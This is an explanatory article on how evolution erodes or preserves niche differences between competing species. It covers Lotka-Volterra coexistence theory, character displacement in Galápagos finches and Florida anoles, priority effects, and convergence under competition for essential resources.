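# How Evolution Erodes or Preserves Niche Differences Between Competitors

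## When two competitors can coexist

Organisms compete when they harm one another by drawing on the same limited supply of food, space, light or other resources. When two species compete, the better competitor often drives the other extinct by keeping it from replacing its losses, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. Yet many competing species persist together in meadows, lakes and soils. The usual explanation is that two competitors can coexist if they differ enough in what limits them to make up for any gap in competitive ability.

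That explanation treats the competitors' traits as fixed. But populations evolve, sometimes as fast as their numbers rise and fall. A plant may evolve deeper roots or a bird a thicker bill, which changes how much each species takes from its rival. Determining whether coexistence lasts as competitors evolve first requires an exact statement of when two competitors can coexist.

Peter Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, says that two competitors living in the same place coexist stably only if each species recovers after being reduced to low numbers. Their populations can fluctuate widely, as long as neither stays rare.

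### The coexistence condition

The standard model is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out independently in the 1920s and 1930s. With N1 and N2 for the abundances of the two species, it reads:

dN1/dt = r1·N1(1 − α11·N1 − α12·N2)

dN2/dt = r2·N2(1 − α21·N1 − α22·N2)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. The intrinsic growth rate ri is the per-individual rate at which species i would grow without competition from either species. The competition coefficient αij is the fraction of ri that species i loses for each individual of species j present. So α11 and α22 measure how much each species limits its own growth, and α12 and α21 measure how much each limits the other's.

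Suppose that species 1 has the place to itself. It grows until 1 − α11·N1 reaches zero, which happens at N1 = 1/α11. Now add a handful of individuals of species 2, too few to crowd anyone. Dividing the second equation by N2, and then setting N1 to 1/α11 and N2 to zero, gives their growth rate per individual, the invasion growth rate:

r2(1 − α21/α11)

When species 2 is rare among residents of species 1, it grows at the rate r2(1 − α21/α11). When species 1 is rare among residents of species 2, it grows at r1(1 − α12/α22). Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019) derive both rates in this form in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*. The ratio α21/α11 is the fraction of its growth that species 2 loses to competition from the residents. If the ratio is 0.75, species 2 grows at a quarter of its full rate. If it is above 1, species 2 declines, because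 each resident harms species 2 more than it harms its own species. Both species recover from rarity when both ratios are below 1.

Niche overlap, ρ, is the geometric mean of these two fractions. The competitive ability ratio, κ1/κ2, is the square root of one divided by the other:

ρ = √(α12·α21 / (α11·α22))

κ1/κ2 = √(α21·α22 / (α12·α11))

Overlap, ρ, is 0 when the species do not affect each other. It is 1 when the two species, on average, harm each other as much as they harm themselves. The niche difference is 1 − ρ. The ratio κ1/κ2 is above 1 when species 1 is the stronger competitor.

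Multiplying ρ by κ1/κ2 cancels α12 and α22 and leaves α21/α11. Dividing ρ by κ1/κ2 leaves α12/α22. The invasion growth rates therefore become:

species 2: r2(1 − ρ·κ1/κ2)

species 1: r1(1 − ρ·κ2/κ1)

The rate for species 2 is positive when κ1/κ2 is below 1/ρ, and the rate for species 1 is positive when κ1/κ2 is above ρ. Together they give Chesson's coexistence condition:

ρ < κ1/κ2 < 1/ρ

In this model, the intrinsic growth rates, r1 and r2, affect how quickly the competitors reach the final outcome, but not what that outcome is.

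The condition allows two species to coexist if their competitive abilities are similar enough, and how similar they must be depends on their niche overlap, ρ. At ρ = 0.9 the stronger species can be only about 11% better before it excludes the weaker, while at ρ = 0.1 it can be up to ten times better. At ρ = 1 the condition can't be met. Even perfectly matched species then have no tendency to recover from rarity, so their numbers drift until chance removes one of them. ρ can also exceed 1, when the species harm each other more than they harm themselves. Yamamichi, Gibbs and Levine (2022) explain in *Integrating eco-evolutionary dynamics and modern coexistence theory* that the winner in that case may be whichever species was common first.

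The biological meaning of ρ and κ is clearest in a model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur, in which animals eat several kinds of food. In Chesson's version of the model, a species' κ is the amount it harvests when food is most plentiful minus the amount an individual needs to replace itself, all divided by how sensitively the species' growth responds to the food supply. The overlap, ρ, depends on which foods the two species eat. If one species eats more of every food in the same proportion, its κ changes but ρ stays the same. An advantage in κ therefore matters only to the extent that the two species eat the same foods, which is why the coexistence condition multiplies the ratio of the two κs by ρ.

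Much of the literature calls κ1/κ2 the fitness ratio, but this name is misleading. As Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) point out in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, two coexisting species both have a long-run average growth rate of zero, so they are equally fit in the evolutionary sense. The term "competitive ability" avoids this confusion.

### A pair with half its niche in common

Take ρ = 0.5, so that the two species can coexist while κ1/κ2 lies between 0.5 and 2. Setting both equations to zero gives the abundances at which they settle. Species 2 ends up at (1 − ρ·κ1/κ2)/(1 − ρ²) of the number it would reach alone, and species 1 at (1 − ρ·κ2/κ1)/(1 − ρ²). Let species 1 start level with species 2 and then pull ahead:

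| κ1/κ2 | Invasion growth rate of species 2 | Species 2, share of its abundance alone | Species 1, share of its abundance alone | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 × r2 | 67% | 67% | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 × r2 | 33% | 89% | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

Species 2 declines long before it is excluded. At a ratio of 1.5 the condition is still comfortably met and species 2 could recover from rarity, but its population is already half what it was when the two species were evenly matched. The decline is linear, at about 7 percentage points for every 0.1 added to the ratio, all the way to the boundary. Checking only whether both species are present would therefore miss the decline until species 2 disappeared.

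As the ratio rises, species 1 gains less than species 2 loses. Between ratios of 1 and 1.5, species 1 gains 22 points and species 2 loses 33. Between 1.5 and 2, species 1 gains 11 and species 2 loses another 33. The last column is what Carroll, Cardinale and Nisbet (2011) call the relative yield total. Their paper, *Niche and fitness differences relate the maintenance of diversity to ecosystem function*, shows that for coexisting consumers in MacArthur's model, this total rises when the niche difference grows. It also rises when the competitors become more evenly matched, which they had not expected.

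Greater overlap in what the two species depend on has the same effect on the weaker one, even when neither becomes a better competitor. If the ratio stays at 1.5 and ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, species 2 falls from 33% to about 16% of its solitary abundance. It reaches zero at ρ = 2/3, where 1/ρ equals 1.5.

The equations treat population size as a continuous quantity, but real populations consist of individuals whose births and deaths depend partly on chance. Badali and Zilman (2019), in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion*, added random births and deaths to the same model and computed how long it takes, on average, for chance to remove one species. When the niches are separate, that time grows exponentially with population size, so for large populations it is effectively forever. When overlap is complete, it grows much more slowly, as a power of population size.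 At partial overlap, the time combines both kinds of growth, and the exponential part weakens as overlap approaches 1. Their main calculations concern evenly matched species. It seems safe to infer that a competitor already reduced to a third of its former numbers is more likely to be lost by chance than the table suggests, particularly if its population was small before the decline.

### How far the condition can be trusted

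For two species that follow the Lotka-Volterra equations, the condition is exact. Song and colleagues note that it also applies, with redefined coefficients, to some other models, including a common one for annual plants. Outside that family, whether each species can grow when rare does not always determine whether the two coexist. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) describes mutual invasion as sufficient for coexistence but not necessary, because a species that fails to establish itself from a few individuals may succeed from many. Barabás and colleagues give an example in which each species needs a minimum density of its own kind to grow, so neither can invade the other, yet both persist if both start abundant. They also construct a pair of very similar species in which one invades the other's population and then fails to persist.

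The simple condition for two competitors to coexist does not extend to three or more. Three species may each beat one rival and lose to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each can then invade, yet the swings in their numbers may grow until some are lost. The condition therefore describes pairs well and is a guide to the forces at work in larger groups.

A negative invasion growth rate also does not show how soon exclusion will happen. The research summary in Technion's *Theoretical community ecology* argues that it is often better to ask how long two species last together, because disturbance keeps real communities from ever reaching their end state. It reports that similarity in competitive strength often matters more to how long they last than difference in resource use.

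### Why a pair does not stay put

The coefficients describe two species in a particular place, so a pair that meets the condition in one setting may fail it in another. Lyu and Alexander (2022), in *Competition contributes to both warm and cool range edges*, grew seven lowland and seven highland plant species at three elevations in the Swiss Alps and estimated ρ and the competitive difference for pairs of species. Of the highland pairs, 63% met the condition at 1,900 metres, inside their natural range, compared with 40% at 890 metres, below it. Coexistence was lost outside the plants' ranges mostly because niche differences were smaller. There were few pairs, however, and several of the trends were no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for measurement error. Temperature can also affect whether a pair meets the condition. *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological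 Coexistence Theory* used the same inequality to forecast how much warming it would take for one fruit fly species to exclude another.

The surroundings changed in those cases, but evolution changes the species themselves, through selection and inheritance. Selection occurs when individuals with some versions of a trait leave more offspring than individuals with others. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. Multiplying the strength of selection by heritability gives the expected change from one generation to the next, a rule that animal and plant breeders have long used. If the birds that breed have bills 1 millimetre deeper than the average of their generation, and heritability is 0.1, their offspring will have bills about 0.1 millimetres deeper than that average.

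Selection acts on traits such as bills, roots and digestive enzymes, and so changes ρ and κ1/κ2 indirectly. In *The evolution of niche overlap and competitive differences*, Pastore, Barabás and colleagues (2021) modelled this process with a single trait. Each species has an average trait value, individuals with similar values compete most strongly, and growth is fastest at one particular value. Species that move apart along the trait axis overlap less, but each grows more slowly the farther it is from that value. Evolution of one trait therefore changes both sides of the coexistence condition.

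In an eco-evolutionary feedback, changes in population size alter selection, and the traits that evolve in response alter population size, on the same timescale. Members of a common species mostly meet their own kind, so selection favours those that cope well with their own kind. When the species becomes rare, they mostly meet the rival, and selection favours coping with the rival. Yamamichi and colleagues show that a single measurement of ρ and κ1/κ2 can mislead for this reason. In one earlier model that they re-examined, the pair never entered the coexistence window, yet both species persisted because the evolving one became a stronger competitor whenever it grew rare. A measurement taken while evolution is still under way doesn't show how ρ and κ1/κ2 will change.

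Selection can move a pair of competitors between coexistence and exclusion by changing their competitive ability ratio, their niche overlap, or both. Only the ratio changes when one competitor gets better at using resources that both already use. How long the other then persists depends on how steadily the improvement continues. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* reports that, among strains of baker's yeast and the bacterium *Lactobacillus plantarum*, the difference in competitive ability accounted for 48% of the variation in how strongly pairs coexisted, and the niche difference accounted for under 9%. The experiment measured competitive ability by the abundance each species reaches alone, a rougher measure than κ.

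Evolution probably changes the fitness ratio and the niche overlap, ρ, together in most cases. Suppose that α11 and α22 are 1, that α12 and α21 are 0.5, and that species 1 evolves to do more damage to species 2, raising only α21, to 0.75. The fitness ratio rises from 1 to 1.22 and ρ from 0.5 to 0.61, so the fitness difference grows and the range of fitness ratios that allows coexistence shrinks. Song and colleagues found this link almost everywhere in models that derive the coefficients from how species consume resources, but whether the two quantities rose together or moved in opposite directions depended on the details of the model.

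Evolution can also reduce niche overlap, the possibility ecologists have studied longest. Two species compete hardest for the resources they share, so individuals that use other resources have an advantage. Over many generations, this selection can make the species more different than they were when they met, a result called character displacement.

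## How competition drives species apart

Suppose two species of seed-eating bird differ in average bill size, but the largest-billed birds of the small-billed species eat much the same seeds as the smallest-billed birds of the large-billed species. When seeds run short, these overlapping birds lose food to both species, while birds at the far ends of the size range lose it mostly to their own species. The overlapping birds therefore leave fewer offspring. Because bill size is heritable, the next generation of the small-billed species has slightly smaller bills on average, and that of the large-billed species has slightly larger ones. The two species now eat fewer seeds in common, so niche overlap, ρ, falls.

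A bird with an extreme bill has few rivals but may have little to eat, because the environment supplies more of some seeds than of others. Divergence stops when further change in its bill would lose the bird as much food through scarcity as it would gain through reduced competition.

### Where divergence stops

Morita and Yamamichi (2024), in *Character displacement or priority effects*, put this balance into a simple model. It rests on the same assumptions as Pastore and colleagues' one-trait model, with x1 and x2 for the two species' average trait values. The number of offspring that an individual of species 1 would produce without competition, λ1, is highest at one best value, xλ, and falls off on either side:

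λ1 = λmax · exp[−s(x1 − xλ)²]

The constant s sets how steeply it falls. The harm that each individual of species 2 does to species 1 is greatest when the two species have the same trait value:

α12 = αmax · exp[−(x1 − x2)²]

In each generation species 1 multiplies by λ1/(1 + α11·N1 + α12·N2), where N1 and N2 are the two abundances. Its average trait shifts in whichever direction raises this factor, and it shifts faster the more heritable variation the species has. Differentiating the logarithm of the factor with respect to x1 shows what drives the shift. Fecundity pulls the trait towards xλ with strength 2s(x1 − xλ). Competition pushes it away from x2 with strength 2C(x1 − x2), where C is very nearly the share of all the crowding on species 1 that species 2 causes. The trait stops moving when the two are equal:

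s(x1 − xλ) = C(x1 − x2)

In Morita and Yamamichi's main example, s is 1, the best value is 0 and species 2 is fixed at −0.1. Species 1 settles at 0.1 if species 2 causes half of the crowding, at 0.4 if it causes four-fifths, and at 0.9 if it causes nine-tenths. A rare competitor therefore causes almost no displacement, however similar it is, while an abundant one can push a species far from the value at which it grows best.

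The direction in which competition pushes each species depends on where they start. If their average traits are identical, competition pushes them in neither direction, because a small shift either way reduces competition by the same tiny amount. Once their averages differ, competition widens the gap.

### From a pattern in birds to a model

In 1947 the ornithologist David Lack noticed that the medium ground finch was unusually small on Daphne Major, a Galápagos island that lacked the small ground finch. He reasoned that the medium species had taken over the small seeds its missing competitor would have eaten. In 1956 the entomologists William Brown and Edward O. Wilson named the opposite process character displacement. They proposed that closely related species that harm one another evolve to differ more where they live together than where each lives alone. Biologists call populations that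 live alongside the competitor sympatric and those that live apart from it allopatric.

Brown and Wilson described a pattern and a cause, but did not work out how far or how fast species would diverge. Montgomery Slatkin (1980) and Mark Taper and Ted Case (1985) did so with quantitative genetics, the mathematics of traits that many genes influence. Govaert, Fronhofer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks* that such models start from a population's existing heritable variation, usually treat the trait values as a bell curve, and follow the curve's average and sometimes its width as population sizes change. Adaptive dynamics instead assumes that useful mutations are so rare that population sizes settle between one and the next. Quantitative genetics suits character displacement in the wild better, because species may diverge within a few generations, long before their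 numbers settle. The models of Slatkin and of Taper and Case also allow the amount of genetic variation to change during displacement, whereas Morita and Yamamichi hold it constant.

### What a claimed case must show

Sympatric and allopatric populations can come to differ without competition. In *Revisiting Grant and Grant 2006* (Sridhar 2017), the evolutionary biologist Peter Grant says that when he reviewed the evidence for competition's role in the early 1970s, he found it generally weak because each pattern had other possible explanations. Over the following decade, critics used statistics to show that many of the differences between species living together were no larger than expected by chance.

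In 1992 Dolph Schluter and Donald McPhail set out six criteria that a convincing case must meet:

1. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern.
2. The difference between populations is genetic, and not only an effect of growing up in different conditions.
3. The difference evolved where the species met. If only species that already differed had managed to settle together, the result would look the same.
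4. The trait affects which resources the animals or plants use.
5. Places with and without the competitor are otherwise similar.
6. Independent evidence shows that similar individuals compete.

Few studies have met all six criteria. Stuart and Losos (2013), in *Ecological Character Displacement*, reviewed 144 reported cases and judged nine (6%) to be strong. Germain, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Moving Character Displacement beyond Characters Using Contemporary Coexistence Theory*, cite the same review and put the share that met every criterion at 5%. They add that studies most often fail the criterion concerning competition itself.

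The low figure reflects how demanding the criteria are and is not evidence that displacement is rare. Most researchers compared populations long after any divergence, when its possible causes are hard to tell apart. Identifying the cause is much easier when researchers can watch a competitor arrive.

### Ground finches in a drought

The medium ground finch of Daphne Major, *Geospiza fortis*, weighs about 18 grams and eats mostly small seeds. Large-billed birds of this species can also break open the woody fruits of the plant *Tribulus cistoides*, which the smallest birds never attempt. In late 1982, two females and three males of the large ground finch, *G. magnirostris*, began to breed on the island. Birds of this species weigh about 30 grams, live mainly on *Tribulus* seeds, and extract them about three times as fast as *G. fortis* can. Peter and Rosemary Grant, who had followed the island's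 finches since 1973, expected that enough of the newcomers would use up the *Tribulus* seeds and leave large-billed *G. fortis* without their reserve food.

*Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2006) describes character displacement that occurred 22 years after *G. magnirostris* arrived. The *G. magnirostris* population reached about 350 birds in 2003. Almost no rain fell that year or the next, and neither species bred. At the start of 2004 there were about 150 *G. magnirostris* and 235 *G. fortis*, so the two populations had about the same total mass. A year later, 13 *G. magnirostris* and 83 *G. fortis* were left. All 68 dead birds that the Grants examined had empty stomachs.

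An earlier drought, in 1977, provides a comparison because *G. magnirostris* visited the island only occasionally then. The selection figures below are the average bill size of survivors minus that of the whole population before the drought, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individuals vary). A negative figure means that birds with smaller bills survived better.

| | 1977 drought | 2004 drought |
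|---|---|---|
| Rainfall in the year | 24 mm | 25 mm |
| *G. magnirostris* present | 2 to 14 visitors | about 150 residents |
| Selection on bill size, male *G. fortis* | +0.80 | −1.02 |
| Selection on bill size, female *G. fortis* | +0.74 | −0.92 |

The offspring of the 2004 survivors had bills 0.70 standard deviations smaller than the generation before the drought. Multiplying the strength of selection by the heritability of bill size had predicted a change between 0.66 and 1.00 standard deviations. The observed change was the largest evolutionary change the Grants had seen in 33 years.

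*A beak size locus in Darwin's finches facilitated character displacement* (2016) identified a region of the genome, containing the gene HMGA2, that has one version associated with large bills and another with small bills. During the drought, the selection coefficient against the large-billed genotypes was 0.59, so their fitness was about 41% of the favoured genotype's. According to the Grants, this region accounted for about a third of the shift in bill size.

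The evidence for competition depends on comparing two droughts on one island, with no replicate. Small bills were also favored in the 1980s, when at most 24 *G. magnirostris* lived on the island, because heavy rains had left small seeds plentiful and large ones scarce. The Grants saw no such change in the weather before 2004, and *G. fortis* fed on *Tribulus* only half as often as in other years. But they did not measure the seed supply that year, and they told Sridhar they regretted it.

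Bills stayed small until the fieldwork ended in 2012, though competition may not be the whole reason. The Grants think interbreeding helped hold the average bill size steady, because *G. fortis* received genes from one smaller species and one larger species in roughly equal amounts.

### Lizards that moved up the trees

The green anole, *Anolis carolinensis*, was the only anole lizard native to the south-eastern United States until the brown anole, *A. sagrei*, spread there from Cuba. The two species live in similar habitat and have overlapping diets. In *Rapid evolution of a native species following invasion by a congener*, Stuart, Campbell and colleagues (2014) studied them on small islands that dredging had created in a Florida lagoon.

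In 1995 the researchers chose six islands where only green anoles lived and paired them by size. They tossed a coin to decide which island in each pair would receive brown anoles. They released 40 on each of those islands, and later 40 more on the largest of the three. Within three months the green anoles there were perching higher than those on the other three islands, and they still were in 1998.

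The move to higher perches was a change in behaviour. Higher perches are narrower, smoother and less steady, so the researchers predicted that the green anoles would also evolve larger toepads with more lamellae, the scales that make the pads stick. In 2010 they compared six islands that brown anoles had colonised since 1995 with five they had not reached. The green anoles on the invaded islands had larger toepads and more lamellae for their body size. If the invaders arrived in 1995, the earliest possible date, the populations had about 20 generations to diverge. They diverged at average rates of 0.091 standard deviations per generation for toepad area and 0.077 for lamellae, or roughly 1.8 and 1.5 standard deviations in total.

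The researchers tested the main alternative explanations to competition. To check that the difference was genetic, they collected pregnant females from four invaded and four uninvaded islands and raised their young in identical conditions. The young from invaded islands still had larger toepads, although the researchers could not rule out an effect of the mothers' own surroundings. They also compared about 122,000 genetic markers in 379 lizards and found no sign that populations on invaded islands were more closely related to each other than to those on uninvaded islands. Large toepads had therefore probably evolved separately on each island. Invaded and uninvaded islands did not differ in tree height or in the variety of plants.

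It is also unlikely that brown anoles could settle only where green anoles already had large toepads, because all ten populations that the researchers had released on islands in the lagoon survived. The invaders missed the five islands where green anoles perched lowest, but the chance of that happening by luck was one in 462.

However, the experiment on young lizards covered only eight islands, and the result for toepad area only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.043 on a one-sided test). The resource the two species compete for is also less certain than in the finches. Stuart and colleagues think that space is important and food may be, but there is some evidence that the species also eat each other, which could drive them apart even if they shared no resource. But on the remaining criteria, the lizard study is stronger than the finch study because it has replicate islands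 and an experimental introduction.

### Diverged traits and easier coexistence

The researchers did not measure in either case whether the two species could coexist more easily after diverging. Germain and colleagues argue that traits alone are a poor guide to this. A researcher may measure a trait that has little to do with competition, or may miss a change in a combination of traits. In one test on plants, only two of 11 traits had diverged more in sympatry, so a study that left out those two would have missed the effect. A species may also evolve larger bills in one place and smaller bills in another, so that the average across sites does not change even though overlap fell in both.

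One proposed test measures competition directly by comparing the invasion growth rates of populations that evolved with the competitor and populations that evolved apart from it. If divergence has weakened competition, the populations that evolved with the competitor should grow faster. Researchers can run this test without knowing which traits matter, but it gives only the combined effect of niche overlap and the competitive ability ratio. Separating the two requires extra treatments, such as growing each species without competitors.

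A fall in niche overlap may not be enough for competitors to coexist, because their competitive abilities can also change. Suppose ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The stronger species can then be up to 1.67 times as good a competitor without excluding the weaker one, up from 1.25 times. But if the competitive ability ratio rises from 1.1 to 1.7 over the same period, the pair goes from coexistence to exclusion, even though their niches overlap less.

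Germain and colleagues do not expect this to be the usual outcome, and predict that gaps in competitive ability will tend to shrink in sympatry while niche differences grow. When they wrote, researchers had discussed this only verbally, without a formal model or experiment. Hausch, Fox and Vamosi (2017), in *Coevolution of competing Callosobruchus species does not stabilize coexistence*, point out, however, that displacement can make coexistence less stable overall if selection also widens the gap in competitive ability. Most models of displacement, including those of Slatkin and of Taper and Case, cannot capture this effect because they hold each species' overall competitive ability fixed. In Hausch and colleagues' experiment, beetles that had evolved alongside a competitor were no better at invading its population than beetles that had evolved apart from it.

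The gap might widen because the species that moves away often moves to poorer resources. For example, the small seeds available to small-billed *G. fortis* each provide little energy. Morita and Yamamichi cite work on spadefoot toads in which smaller body size reduced competition between two species, but also reduced the number of eggs and the survival rate. A displaced species may thus face less competition but survive and reproduce less well. The net effect depends on how much poorer the new resources are. Models that calculate ρ and κ1/κ2 from the same trait could be used to study this.

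### When the second species arrives too late

The same trade-off between avoiding a rival and growing well can also prevent coexistence if the first species has time to adapt before the second arrives. A priority effect occurs when the outcome of competition depends on which species arrived first. Morita and Yamamichi used their model to study when evolution would lead to displacement and when it would strengthen the priority effect.

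In the main example, species 1 starts out alone and poorly adapted, with a trait value of 0.5 when the best value is 0. With no competitor to push it away, it closes 2% of the remaining distance each generation. Species 2 arrives later, with a trait value fixed at −0.1 and about a tenth of species 1's initial numbers. The model varies only the date of arrival.

If species 2 arrives in generation 25, species 1 has reached only about 0.30 and does not yet use the local resources well, so a few individuals of species 2 would multiply by about 1.16 per generation. As species 2 becomes common, it causes a growing share of the crowding on species 1, until selection away from species 2 is stronger than selection toward the best value. Species 1 then diverges, and both species persist.

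If species 2 arrives in generation 50, species 1 has already reached a value of about 0.18. A small population of species 2 would grow by less than 1% per generation at first, and within three more generations it would decline. Species 2 never becomes common enough to drive species 1 away, so species 1 continues to the best value and species 2 goes extinct.

Species 1 would have been about 20 times as numerous alone as it is when coexisting with species 2. Solving the equations for the final state after the early arrival gives species 1 a trait value of about 0.79, at which it produces only 54% of the offspring that it could at the best value. It makes up about 5% of the combined population. Between the arrival of species 2 and that final state, niche overlap falls from about 0.94 to 0.50, and the competitive ability ratio falls from about 0.92 to 0.54. The weaker species needs a ratio above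 0.50 to persist, so the pair coexists by a small margin.

In the model, the timing of species 2's arrival decides the outcome only if two species with the same trait value would harm each other more than themselves, and if their maximum fecundities are nearly equal. When competition between the species is weaker, they coexist or species 2 disappears regardless of when it arrives, depending on which species is more fecund. More genetic variation in species 1 makes exclusion more likely, because species 1 adapts faster before species 2 arrives. A larger group of arrivals makes displacement more likely, even when they arrive late.

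Some laboratory evidence supports the idea that early adaptation shuts out later arrivals. Morita and Yamamichi cite an experiment with two species of archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria. When the first species had time to adapt, the second species' population was 63% smaller than when the two arrived together and neither had adapted. In another experiment, with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a short period of evolving together weakened priority effects (the effects of arrival order), possibly because the strains had come to use different resources.

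The model leaves out several things that could change the result. Only species 1 evolves, although in nature both species usually would, and a newcomer that could adapt might escape exclusion by shifting its own trait away from species 1's. The model also has only one trait, with the same best value for both species. Late arrival ends in exclusion because of this shared best value. By the time species 1 has finished adapting to the place, the difference between its trait and the newcomer's has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.1.

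## How selection makes competitors more alike

Selection can also make competing species more similar (character convergence). Convergence increases niche overlap, ρ, so the species can coexist only if they differ less in competitive ability. Whether competitors converge or diverge depends largely on how wide a range of resources is worth using, whether one resource can replace another, and how much an organism gains by specialising.

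### A narrow range of resources

A species can escape a rival only if there is enough food away from the rival's position. Hernández-García, López and colleagues (2009), in *Species competition*, analyse a form of the Lotka-Volterra equations in which each species has a position x on a line, such as the size of seed it eats. One curve, K, gives the number of individuals that the environment can support at each position. Another, G, gives the harm that two species do to each other, as a fraction of the harm each does to itself. When both are bell curves:

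K(x) = exp[−(x/w)²]

G(d) = exp[−(d/c)²]

Here d is the distance between two species, w is the width of the usable range, and c is the distance over which species compete strongly. In this model ρ equals G(d), and κ1/κ2 equals K(x1)/K(x2).

Put one species at x and the other at −x, on opposite sides of the best position. They are equally good competitors and ρ is below 1, so they coexist. But, as in Morita and Yamamichi's model, selection pulls each species towards the best position and pushes it away from its rival. Differentiating the growth rate of an individual at x gives a pull of 2x/w² and a push of (4x/c²)·ρ/(1 + ρ). Since ρ/(1 + ρ) is never more than one half, the push never exceeds 2x/c². If w is smaller than c, the pull is stronger wherever the species start, and both evolve towards the centre. With w = 1 and c = 2, the pair's room for coexistence shrinks as follows:

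| Distance of each species from the centre | Niche overlap, ρ | Largest κ1/κ2 that allows coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Both species survive only if they evolve toward the centre at similar rates. In this example, the slower one starts to die out once it is more than five-thirds as far from the centre as the faster one, because the faster species' advantage is then too large for the remaining niche difference to offset. A species with less heritable variation is therefore at risk even if the two started out equal.

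If the supply curve is wider than the competition curve (w > c), the push is stronger near the centre and the species move apart. Hernández-García and colleagues found that when both curves are bell-shaped, a continuous range of species can coexist if the supply curve is wider, but not if it is narrower. Where supply is uniform and the competition curve is more box-like than a bell, species instead settle at separate positions about 1.4 competition widths apart.

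Competitors can also divide up a range of environmental conditions. *Species packing in eco-evolutionary models of seasonally fluctuating environments* (Kremer and Klausmeier, 2017) models species that share a single resource but grow best at different states of a fluctuating environment, such as different temperatures. When the fluctuations are small, evolution leaves only one species, whose preference matches the average state. In one set of runs, a second species could persist once the amplitude rose from about 3.5 to 4 in the model's units, and larger fluctuations supported up to eight species.

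But a wide range does not protect every niche difference. In one of their fluctuating environments, six species coexist stably as long as preferences stay fixed. When the preferences evolve, the two species that prefer the lowest states converge, and so do the two that prefer the highest.

### Resources that cannot replace one another

Two resources are substitutable if a consumer can use one in place of the other, as a finch can eat small seeds when large ones run short. Nitrogen and phosphorus are both essential to plants, so extra nitrogen can't make up for a lack of phosphorus. When competition makes an essential resource scarce, selection favours individuals that are better at getting it, because no other resource can replace it. The ecologist Peter Abrams showed in 1987 that competition for such resources can make species converge. *Character Convergence under Competition for Nutritionally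 Essential Resources* (Fox and Vasseur, 2008) models two species and two resources, with an uptake trait that evolves and fixed requirements that differ between the species.

A simplified version shows how this works. To produce one new individual, species A needs two units of resource 1 and one of resource 2, and species B needs the reverse. Each species devotes a share u of its uptake effort to resource 1 and the rest to resource 2. If R1 and R2 are the amounts available and the death rate is 1, species A grows at:

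min[u·R1/2, (1 − u)·R2] − 1

Whichever resource allows less growth sets a species' growth rate. Without consumers there would be 10 units of each resource, and each renews at a rate equal to its shortfall from 10. When species A lives alone, it depletes resource 1 more than resource 2, and selection raises the share of effort it puts into resource 1 until both resources limit it equally, at 84%. Species B, living alone, evolves to 16%. When the two evolve together, A settles at 67% and B at 33%, because each depletes the resource that the other had in surplus, and the other then has to put more effort into getting it.

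After each species has adapted alone, a few B individuals arriving among A residents decline because they take up too little of resource 1. They can increase only after raising their effort on it from 16% to above 42%. A few A individuals arriving among B residents face the same problem in reverse. Evolving apart has therefore created a priority effect, in which the resident species excludes the newcomer unless the newcomer adapts before it dies out.

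Once the two species have converged, both need three units of each resource to hold steady, so neither can deplete a resource below what the other needs. If their traits then stopped evolving, neither would recover after becoming rare. Continued evolution lets the rarer species recover. When A becomes more common, resource 1 becomes scarcer, and after both species have adjusted their effort, A grows more slowly than B because it needs more of that resource. The two can therefore converge in uptake and still coexist, as long as their requirements differ and evolution keeps pace with changes in resource levels.

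The result is different if the competitors differ only in uptake. In *Evolution of resource specialisation in competitive metacommunities*, Wickman, Diehl and Brännström (2019) studied such consumers, assuming that each uses more of whichever resource it takes up more easily. If the resources are essential enough, each consumer mostly depletes the resource that limits its rival, so two consumers cannot coexist stably even before they evolve, and evolution always leaves only one. Wickman and colleagues note that the assumption may fail for plants and algae, whose chemical make-up can dictate how much of each nutrient they use.

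Many species of plankton live in apparently uniform water on a few resources, which is known as the paradox of the plankton. In the standard model of competition for essential resources, as many species can coexist stably as there are resources, and more can coexist if their numbers keep fluctuating. Shoresh, Hegreness and Kishony (2008) added mutations to this model in *Evolution exacerbates the paradox of the plankton* and found that evolution severely destabilised communities that had been ecologically stable. Communities that assembled through evolution contained far fewer species than there were resources. In an earlier talk, *Can high biodiversity evolve in a uniform environment?*, Shoresh (2007) gave the typical number of species as under a dozen, even with hundreds of resources.

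Studies of competition for two resources had suggested that evolution might occasionally cause extinctions by producing a species superior to all others. Shoresh and colleagues found a different cause of extinction. Species evolve to deplete their limiting resources faster, and every other species needs those resources too. For example, species A might need resource 1 at a level of at least 2 and deplete it to that level, while species B needs only 1.5 and is limited by another resource. If a mutant of A can live on 1.4, it spreads and lowers resource 1 to 1.4, and B dies out even though resource 1 had never limited it before.

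Diversity stayed low even when the researchers added trade-offs to the model, so that getting better at using one resource made a species worse at using others. One likely reason is that species A has more of the other resources than it can use, so it can lose some ability to take them up without growing more slowly. Trade-offs may also be weaker in practice than in models, since *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* reports no trade-off between competitive abilities for different resources in algae that evolved in the laboratory.

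Like adaptive dynamics, these simulations assume that useful mutations are rare. More frequent mutation would maintain a changing set of similar species, although few would last if mutation stopped. But trait change can also increase diversity. In a model by Klauschies et al. (2016), feedback between abundances and traits allowed more species to coexist than there were limiting resources. This happened over a broad range of conditions, and small trait changes were enough.

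### A generalist that replaces two specialists

Even when resources are substitutable, a generalist may outcompete two specialists, depending on how much uptake of one resource an organism gives up to take in more of another. This trade-off favours specialists if total uptake is greatest when an organism concentrates on one resource, and generalists if it is greatest when uptake is balanced.

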